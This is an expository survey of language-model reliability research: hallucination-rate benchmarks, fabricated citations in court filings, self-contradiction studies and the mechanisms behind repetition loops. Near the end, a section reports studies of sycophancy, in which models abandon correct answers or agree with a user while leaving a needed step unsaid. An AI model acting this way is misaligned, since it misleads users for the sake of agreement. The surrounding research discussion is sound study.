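The choice of questions matters more. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the older question set to 4% on v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51% and 50%). For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Faulty questions might explain part of Argon's drop, because when a model rarely answers wrongly, a few correct answers marked as wrong can make up much of its error count. Rates from before and after October 2026 aren't comparable. The questions are also deliberately hard, so none of these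 percentages estimates how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

Models may have seen the questions in such tests during training, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

News reports can add to the confusion. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes that figure to AA-Omniscience v1.1, but Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon on that benchmark. The 4.2% may come from confusing Carbon with Argon, whose rate is close to that, or from dividing Carbon's wrong answers by all questions, which gives a similar figure.

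### What has changed since 2025

When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of the 40 models had a net score above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 13. By October 2026 the best score was 54, on a newer version of the test that gives most models lower scores.

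Google's models show most clearly where the improvement came from. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points in the hallucination rate from one model to the next, and Argon continued the decline. These figures are all from the older question set:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
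|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% | 88% | about 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 50% | about 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 8% |

The accuracy of Google's models barely changed in this period and fell slightly at the end, but the models abstained much more often.

The decline hasn't continued everywhere. From Argon to Carbon, the rate rose from 4% to 11% while accuracy rose by ten points, and the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly doubled. From OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate rose from 50% to 59%, but that doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the older questions was 63%. If its accuracy was about the same on v1.1, it answered about 18% or 19% of all questions wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same share if its accuracy was 69%, so it may know more but still guess wrongly just as often.

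Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, so models lose points for guessing. Accuracy on the same questions still counts twice as much as the hallucination rate.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's own measure shows a large improvement, although its exact size is uncertain. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Copies from between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI kept changing the metric after that. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Astra's rate is much lower than Sol's in both versions, but a revision that halved it within hours suggests that the rate depends heavily on how OpenAI runs or scores the test.

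An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. A low rate per claim can still leave a falsehood in nearly half of all long answers, as with the 20-claim biographies described earlier.

Two tests of Google's models disagree about whether hallucination increased or decreased from Argon to Carbon. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首*, that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported, fabricated claims as Argon. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate is almost three times Argon's. Both results can be true, because a model might become more careful about the claims it makes while working on a task but more willing to guess at quiz questions. 凤凰网 reports in another Chinese article, *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), that the still newer Gemini 4 Neon had a record low hallucination rate in Google's internal tests with Antigravity,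 its programming tool. That result can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience figures either.

### When the model has a document

Rates are much lower when the model only has to summarise a text that the user supplies. The software company Vectara ranks models on this task. In October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the best model was Finix S1-32B from the Chinese company AntGroup, with 0.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 0.7%. These results are over a year old, and they are a poor guide to a model's general ability. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult reasoning, mathematics and programming.

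Summarization is an easier case because the facts are already in the prompt, and a model can avoid most errors by staying close to the source's wording. The test measures faithfulness to the source, so a true addition can count as an error. Vectara judges the summaries with a trained classifier, which can miss a subtle change of meaning or object to a fair paraphrase. When the best models all have error rates below 1%, a few such mistakes could change their ranking.

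Professional work with documents is harder, and some tests of it penalise invention without producing a hallucination rate. In Harvey LAB-AA, AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria and the source documents. Work with a material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every criterion. In MLCR-AA, a test with medical records, three language models judge each answer and accept it only if a majority finds it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

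Other tests can barely detect invented references. AA-Briefcase gives agents 91 business tasks with thousands of source files. Its judges grade the finished work against a list of criteria without seeing the sources it cites. They must check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", but must not fail a criterion merely because they can't open a source. This rule is fair to honest work, but a citation of a made-up report with a believable title and date could pass.

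AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, which reduces the risk that a judge favours work from its own family of models. However, only one judge decides each criterion, so the other two can't outvote it when it makes a mistake.

### Answers with web search

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, so its rates don't apply directly to a chatbot that looks things up. Search should help with the rare facts that models are most likely to have missed in training. In the test with pairs of scientists described earlier, models made very few errors once the prompt included profiles of both people. That is roughly the best case for search, because the model didn't have to find the right pages itself.

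A model that does its own searching has to find the right documents, and Artificial Analysis argues that this takes knowledge too. For example, if a programmer asks how to use "MCP" with a certain database, a model can search for the right documentation if it knows that the abbreviation means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. If it misinterprets the abbreviation, it may return a well-sourced answer about something else.

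Search also changes which errors to look for. A model may find the right page but misreport it, as in an unfaithful summary, or it may accurately repeat a page that is wrong. A link beside a claim lets the reader check it, but the linked page may not support the claim.

### Invented references in court filings and papers

References are a useful test of real-world use because they can be looked up, and in law, opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to do so. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations. The article's error about Carbon is a reason for some caution about the totals, but they differ by a factor of eight, so they could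 be well off and still show a rise.

The rise doesn't show that models have become less reliable. As a hypothetical example, if lawyers used AI for 20,000 filings in one year and 1% contained an invented case, there would be 200 bad filings. If they used it for 320,000 filings the next year and the share fell to 0.5%, there would be 1,600. Courts have probably also become more alert to the problem, which would raise the count further. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, which they don't always disclose.

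Counts of court cases with false citations miss many inventions. The best-known database, maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions, so a false citation appears in it only if somebody noticed it and a judge then wrote about it. A case that settles early may leave no such decision, and a lawyer who catches an invented case before filing leaves no public record. These counts also treat a filing with one false citation the same as a filing with 15.

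False citations are easiest to prove when the case doesn't exist. A made-up quotation from a real case takes longer to find because someone has to read the judgment. If the case is real and the quotation is accurate, but the judgment doesn't support the lawyer's argument, lawyers may disagree about whether the citation is false.

Scientific papers have the same problem, and fewer people check them. A program can compare each reference with a catalogue of publications and list those it can't find, but the list will include real works with misspelled titles, preprints that changed their names before publication, and books that the catalogue doesn't cover, so someone has to check it by hand. The program will also miss cases where an author cites a real paper for a finding it doesn't contain. People made mistakes in references long before chatbots existed, so a count of bad references is evidence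 about AI only if the same method finds fewer of them in older papers.

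## Why do language models contradict themselves, and how often?

Language models contradict themselves in three settings. Within one text, a story may give a detective two brothers in its first chapter and call her an only child in the fifth. Within one conversation, a chatbot may say in one reply that a museum closes at five and in another that it closes at six. Across separate conversations, two people who ask the same question may get answers that can't both be true. Readers can notice the first two kinds because both statements are in front of them, but finding the third requires asking the question again and comparing the answers, as researchers do when they use disagreement between answers as a sign of hallucination.

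Some conflicts are hard to notice even within one conversation. *RankJudge* (2026), a program that generates flawed conversations for testing AI judges, includes cases where the assistant calls something the "primary factor" in one turn and "one of several factors" later. Neither statement looks wrong by itself, so a reader has to remember the earlier wording to notice the conflict.

### Two versions of one sentence

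The best-known early rates are for hidden self-contradictions. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) asked four models to describe 30 subjects from Wikipedia. A small program reduced each sentence to simple statements, such as "he; was born; 15 August 1955", and deleted the last part of each statement. The model was then given its own description up to that point and wrote a new sentence to fill the gap. For the computer scientist William T. Freeman, who was born in 1957, ChatGPT gave a birth date of 15 August 1955 the first time and 1960 the second.

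Human annotators decided which pairs of sentences contradicted each other. ChatGPT also judged every pair, giving an explanation and then a yes or no answer. Depending on which model had written the text, ChatGPT found 80% to 89% of the contradictions the annotators had identified, and 73% to 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. When it flagged a pair, it rewrote the original sentence without the disputed detail, so that the text said Freeman "was born in the United States". After three rounds, the program deleted any sentence that ChatGPT still judged to be contradictory.

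| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a conflicting second version | Conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 19.0% | 85.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 82.7% |

The revised texts kept at least 95% of the informative sentences, but just detecting contradictions in ChatGPT's descriptions used 79 times as many tokens as writing the descriptions.

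This method doesn't compare sentences from different places in a text, so its rate is closer to a measure of how often a model had no settled answer. A reader of ChatGPT's descriptions would not have found a contradiction in every sixth sentence. The description that gave 1955 never mentioned 1960, so it could have been entirely consistent and still wrong. Readers did mark visible contradictions in text by GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's conflicting pairs, both versions were false.

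### No record besides the text

A model computes its internal numbers from the text so far, so they can't store a decision that the text doesn't show. A reasoning model can write a decision into its hidden reasoning, but *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns.

Hangman illustrates the problem because the host must keep a chosen word secret while the player guesses letters. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses C. The host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". A model that has only the public conversation receives the same input in both cases, so it gives "yes" the same probability in both and can't be reliably right. Baldelli and colleagues prove this for any game with a secret. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, since a program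 that always chose "cake" would need no memory.

They also tested four open reasoning models, with 50 games for each set-up. After four turns, the test program copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, it asked the model to reveal the word, and in each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Without private memory, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. Models that kept all their hidden reasoning passed in 82% to 98%, and models that kept a short private note, which they rewrote every turn, did about as well (76% to 100%).

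In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Pass rates were 2% to 26% without the private note. With it, three of the models reached 56%, 70% and 96%, but Qwen3 32B rose only from 12% to 18%. That model often revealed the illness, which a private note doesn't prevent.

These failures show that the model had never chosen a secret, but a player would rarely see them in this form because the branches are separate conversations. In a single game, the model's first "yes" would be in the text, so it could keep its later answers consistent. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) tests for contradictions within a single game of Twenty Questions, which the model loses as soon as no possible word fits all its answers. The simulated player sometimes asks questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones, to test whether the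 model will contradict itself.

Stories raise the same difficulty. A model can mention an anonymous letter in chapter two without having selected a sender, and the sender it names in chapter nine has to fit everything in between.

### Details with nothing to settle them

Fiction also needs many details that neither the prompt nor the training data determines. If a character's eyes could be blue, brown or green, the model spreads its probability over all three and sampling picks one. From then on, to stay consistent, the model has to copy the colour from the text instead of choosing again.

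Some evidence suggests that contradictions come from such open choices. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. In stories by two Qwen3 models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. This comparison is a little unfair, because contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, where many tokens are possible even in a consistent story. Comparing contradictory dates with consistent dates would be a better test.

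Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested also made more errors per word when they wrote from a bare premise than when they continued an opening that someone else had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words from a premise and 0.39 from an opening. We would expect this if invented details are the problem, since a model has to invent more of them when it starts from a premise.

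### What length does

A text with $n$ facts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of facts that could conflict. Suppose each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of conflicting. Twenty facts make 190 pairs, and the chance of at least one contradiction is $1-0.999^{190}$, or 17%. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs, and the chance is 99%.

The calculation assumes that any fact can conflict with any other, which is a simplification, since the colour of a door has no bearing on the age of a horse. If the hundred facts came in ten groups of ten, and only facts in the same group could conflict, there would be 450 possible conflicts and a 36% chance of a contradiction. The calculation also treats conflicts as independent, but one wrong fact can conflict with several others, which concentrates the contradictions in fewer texts.

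Li and colleagues measured error rates in stories of up to about 13,000 words. They gave models 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, although many models wrote far less. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to check the stories for 19 types of error, such as changed eye colours and impossible journey times.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
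|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 3.45 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Wrong details and muddled timelines were the most common errors. Some of the 19 error types, such as a dropped plot thread or a sudden change of tone, aren't strictly contradictions.

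The true rates are probably higher. In a trial with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55%, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five. They were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 stories in two days, so they presumably read fast, as many people who read fiction online do.

Error counts in these stories rose roughly in proportion to length. If every pair of facts were equally likely to conflict, the counts would have risen with the square of the length. For some models, *ConWriter* (2026) found fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

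Novel-length stories are a harder test of the pair count. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, chapter by chapter from a fixed outline. In one method, the model worked from a summary of the earlier chapters, which it rewrote after each new chapter. In the other, it kept a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot threads, and could search or reread earlier chapters. Wan and Chen asked a judge model to report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, checked against all the earlier text, because a judge that reads 100,000 words can't list every error. The table gives errors per 10,000 words.

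| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

If all pairs of facts were equally likely to conflict, the last tenth of a 100,000-word story would have 19 times as many contradictions as a complete 10,000-word story, because each fact in that tenth could also conflict with any fact in the other nine-tenths. The measured increase was between 6% and 41%, and part of that comes from dropped plot threads, which the judge counted over the whole story. Longer texts therefore contain more contradictions mainly because they contain more text. Each new fact seems to have only a limited number of earlier facts it could plausibly contradict.

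The rates in this table are far above those of Li and colleagues, but that doesn't mean newer models are worse, because Wan and Chen's judge flags much more. When Wan and Chen inserted pairs of statements that did not conflict, the judge flagged 79% of them as some type of error, usually a change of style. It also listed each planted contradiction under about four types on average. The table is useful for comparing lengths and methods, but not for estimating how many contradictions a reader would find.

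### Does distance matter?

The positions of the errors give little support to the idea that models contradict facts because those facts are far back in the text. Li and colleagues located seven types of error, and for six of them the original fact came, on average, 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. The two were 23% to 31% of the story's length apart, or about 2,100 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The exception was confusion between first-person and third-person narration, with a gap of only 5%. Two points picked at random in a text are, on average, a third of its length apart, so the facts and their contradictions were slightly closer together than two random points would be. However, the checker may have missed more of the distant contradictions, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

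Recent models can find a fact from much earlier in a text when asked. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions in stories, some with about 100,000 words between the two halves, and their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all of them. A weaker judge had found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 to 100,000. These contradictions were conspicuous, though, and the judge was told to look for them. A model writing a scene has no such instruction and has to identify, unprompted, that a sentence about a character's scar depends on chapter three.

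That may be why written records help even when the whole text is available. GPT-5.6 Luna made 8.0 errors per 10,000 words when it wrote a 10,000-word story in one go, with all its earlier text in context. It made 6.7 or 6.8 when it wrote by chapter with only the summary or the record in context, though it could reread earlier text. The chapter methods also used an outline, which could account for the difference.

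A test at 20,000 words avoids this problem, because every version used the same outline. With both the record and the tools for rereading, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 8.4 errors per 10,000 words. Without the record it made 9.4, even though it searched or reread earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31. Without the tools it made 9.8. So neither the record nor access to the exact wording of earlier chapters fully made up for the lack of the other. At 100,000 words, this model confused names 0.75 times per 10,000 words with the summary, but only 0.19 times with the record and tools. A summary can lose or change a name each time the model rewrites it, while an entry in the record stays the same until the model replaces it.

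### Stories by people

Human authors also make continuity errors, so a model's error rate is more informative alongside a human one. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in 207 classic short stories and in models' retellings of them in a modern setting, with a second pass to check the findings. It flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 53% (GPT-4o-mini) of the retellings, depending on which model wrote them. In a separate set of 200 fairy tales, it flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the models' summaries.

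Some summaries became inconsistent because the model left out a necessary event. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary omitted the waking, so the dragon chased the prince when the dragon should have been asleep. The retellings had a different problem. A talking horse is normal in a fairy tale, but if a horse talks in a modern town and nobody reacts, the story has a plot hole because the event doesn't fit the setting, even though no two sentences contradict each other.

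The difference between the originals and the models' versions is more informative than either percentage. On a test set where half the stories had a planted error, the detector was right 74% of the time, about the same as a group of English students (76%), and it sometimes mistook magic or a character's lie for an inconsistency. Many of the flagged originals may therefore be sound. On tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words its accuracy was only 60%, so the figures for any longer originals are less reliable. The human baseline is also demanding, since old tales that are still in print have had many tellers and editors. First drafts by ordinary writers might have more plot holes. All the models in the study are now well out of date.

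### Giving way to the user

The user can also prompt a contradiction during a conversation. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models often wavered on questions with fixed answers, and notes that researchers still had no standard measure of consistency from turn to turn. A model may change a right answer because the user seems doubtful. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. It is a different problem from losing track of a fact, because the earlier answer is still in the conversation but the model gives more weight to agreeing.

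*MultiChallenge* (2025) is a test of 273 conversations, 50 of which check whether a model stays consistent with what it said earlier. In one, the model explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register the device after connecting it to wifi. Later the user says that the e-reader is connected and asks whether all that remains is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, although the device still had to be registered. The user may never notice the missing step, because the model agrees without withdrawing its earlier instruction.

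## Why does one repetition make the next more likely?

A model in a loop copies its earlier text over and over instead of contradicting it. The first detailed measurements of loops date from 2019 and come from models with fewer than two billion parameters, so the measured rates don't describe today's chatbots. But the effect behind loops, in which each repetition makes another more likely, also occurs in newer models.

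### The most probable text is repetitive

Holtzman and colleagues found that the long texts to which GPT-2 gives the highest probabilities are often generic and repetitive, so its loops under beam search were not caused by a bad search. Token probabilities stay high in such a loop, whereas in human writing they rise and fall sharply because people keep using words to which the model gives low probability.

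In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had another early model continue human texts by greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short sequences of consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Random sampling removes most of this repetition. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a similar model, with 750 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats. With top-p sampling at $p=0.9$, the figure was 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human text.

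Welleck and colleagues nevertheless attribute repetition to the model's probabilities themselves, and ultimately to the training objective of predicting the next token. On human-written text, their model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was such a repeat only 49% of the time. This gap does not by itself show that the probabilities are wrong, because even a perfect model could have one. If a repeated word is the actual next word in 60% of cases of some kind, a perfect model gives it a probability of 60%, which makes it the top prediction in all of those cases.

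### Repeating a sentence by hand

Xu and colleagues also tested how repetition changes token probabilities. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

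A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. Even the random strings became more probable with repetition. The probability rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, and reached high values after a few copies. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. Holtzman and colleagues had already seen it in GPT-2 for most of the phrases they tried. The model can't have learned it by imitating human repetition, since only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text consisted of a sentence repeated immediately after itself.

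Self-reinforcement can trap even a model that samples, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and the model copies each with the same probability.

| Probability of copying each token | Chance of copying the whole sentence | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99 |

Sampling therefore works well when a loop has barely begun but poorly once it is established. Greedy decoding does worse because it continues the loop whenever the copied token is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 40%.

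Full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time, can also get stuck on words such as "yeah" and "okay". *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the context of two such models. The more often the word was inserted, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

Diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token, can also repeat themselves. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces this to an input that feeds the model's previous estimate of the text into the next round. A model trained without that input produced almost no repetition. So repetition may depend on feeding a model its own output, whether or not the model writes one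 token at a time.

However, more copies of a word don't make it more likely everywhere. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt and measured the noun's probability in two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested at that position. In a new sentence after the copies, it typically rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. Wang found a decline from the peak in all 13 models, although in one of them it didn't show up in the average over all words.

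In the four models where Wang checked this, the noun was still far more probable in the new sentence after 30 copies than with no copies. But copies beyond the first few mainly made the models more likely to continue the pattern. A list of one repeated noun is very different from a looping paragraph, though the result is consistent with how loops look, since in a loop the model continues a sequence rather than just becoming more likely to use a particular word.

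### Explanations from the training text

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute repetition to language itself. They start with a simplified model that picks each word based only on the one before it. With greedy decoding, every word always has the same successor. The vocabulary is finite, so the text must either end or return to a word it has already used, after which it repeats the same sequence forever.

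For other decoding rules, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}$$

Here $B$ is a table of the probabilities of each word following each other word, and $m$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})$, adds up every word's probability of returning to itself after $2k$ steps, which includes going round a loop of $k$ words twice. Dividing by $m^k$ accounts for the number of paths the text could have taken instead. Under greedy decoding, $m$ is 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

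From this they derive upper bounds on $R$, one of which gets looser when the table contains words with high "inflow". A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after each word in the vocabulary. "The", for instance, is a likely next word after "of", "in", "on" and many others. If many words lead to the same word, the text can easily return to it.

The simplified model's weakness is that it remembers only one word. It gives "oranges" the same probability after "love" whether the sentence has occurred once or ten times, so self-reinforcement can't happen. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memories, but they assume that the differences from the simple model are small, independent and zero on average. Self-reinforcement doesn't fit that assumption because it repeatedly shifts probabilities in the same direction.

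Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause in repetition within the training documents. They sorted the passages of five collections by how many of their word pairs were repeats, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models' output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text. But models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections could differ in how much they repeated, so the amount of repetition in the training text doesn't alone determine the amount in the output.

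In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on the full text of three collections. During training, a mask hid many of the repeated word sequences from the model's attention, so it had to predict later words without using them. For comparison, they hid the same number of random words instead. The table gives the share of word pairs that were repeats when the models generated text with greedy decoding.

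| Training text | Normal training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47% | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| Legal texts | 52% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Web pages | 74% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

This is strong evidence because it comes from an intervention with a sensible control, but it is less clear which cause the experiment isolates. The repetitions were still in the text, and the mask only stopped the model from using them. A model that can rarely use an earlier occurrence has little chance to learn to copy it. The experiment therefore supports an explanation based on learned copying just as well as one based on the data.

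The masking also made the models worse at predicting real text, which suggests that copying is useful. To find out where it helps, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia articles. About half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter related to the article's topic, and a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the probability of the topic words but hardly affected the others. An article about generals will mention generals again, so a model that copies the word will often be right.

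Li and colleagues also used their explanation to reinterpret the work on inflow. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single units. On the Wikipedia articles, this lowered the share of repeated pairs from 47% to 42%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs also repeated within a passage lowered it to 44%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%. So most of the benefit seems to have come from removing repetition rather than from reducing inflow.

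In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but little after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Further training on instructions and responses cut Llama 2 7B's share of repeated pairs from 48% to 15% when the responses contained little repetition, but raised it to 54% with a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia. The two sets differ in other ways too, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap.

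### Copying inside the network

The rival explanation attributes the effect to circuits in the trained network. The best-known of these are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines as attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If the text so far is "a b c a b", an induction head makes "c" more likely to come next.

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's internal representation a record of the token before it. The "c" now carries the information that it came after "b".
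2. At the final "b", the induction head attends to tokens that came after an earlier "b", which leads it to "c".
3. The head raises the probability of "c" as the next token.

If the model picks "c", the same steps then favour "a", then "b", and so on. The process needs two layers because the "c" and the final "b" have no information in common until the first head has added the record (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

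Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the copying doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. That would explain why even Xu and colleagues' random strings became more probable. The effect could also grow with repetition, since each new copy adds another "c" that came after "b". In the text-generating models Wang examined, the total attention to copies of a word increased as the copies multiplied, even though each copy received less.

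Some loops repeat a claim in slightly different words, as GPT-2's passage about stranded whales did. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept-level heads might therefore help to sustain loops like the whale passage.

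In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with up to about three billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity grew as the loop continued.

Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on made normal texts loop, though not immediately. In one example, Gemma 2B finished its sentence about kitchen sinks and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, so a general disturbance of the network can have the same effect. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition to the neurons they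 found and leave the other 70% unexplained.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied both components in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the 3% of heads that scored highest as induction heads sharply reduced looping, and switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced it by up to 40%. Both interventions also badly damaged the model's ability to recognise a pattern from examples in the prompt. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced looping with much less damage to this ability.

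Doan and colleagues propose a chain in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Their main evidence is that switching off both did more damage to pattern recognition than switching off either alone. In a strict chain, though, switching off either one should do as much damage as switching off both, so the two may also work partly in parallel. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another proposal, in which loops arise when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contribution of other heads.

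### One loop, more than one mechanism

The same model can produce identical loops for different reasons. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the Pythia research models the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and decoded greedily. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 82% of the openings led to a loop. For each of these loops, they then made a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, given twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so any internal difference had to come from how the loop began.

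After the human-written opening, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the copied prompt, the probability started low and rose steeply. A few heads contributed most, and some counteracted the loop. Two heads were important in both cases, but after the human-written opening they peaked only at the second cycle, when the text already contained enough repetition to copy. Plausibly, then, one process starts a natural loop and the copying mechanism later reinforces it.

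Top-p sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. After several cycles, loops from copied prompts mostly continued with the same words, while loops from human-written openings were often replaced by another loop with different words. The distinction may not apply to every model, since it was much weaker in the smallest Pythia model and Mahaut and Franzon tested only the Pythia family.

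### A comparison of 17 models

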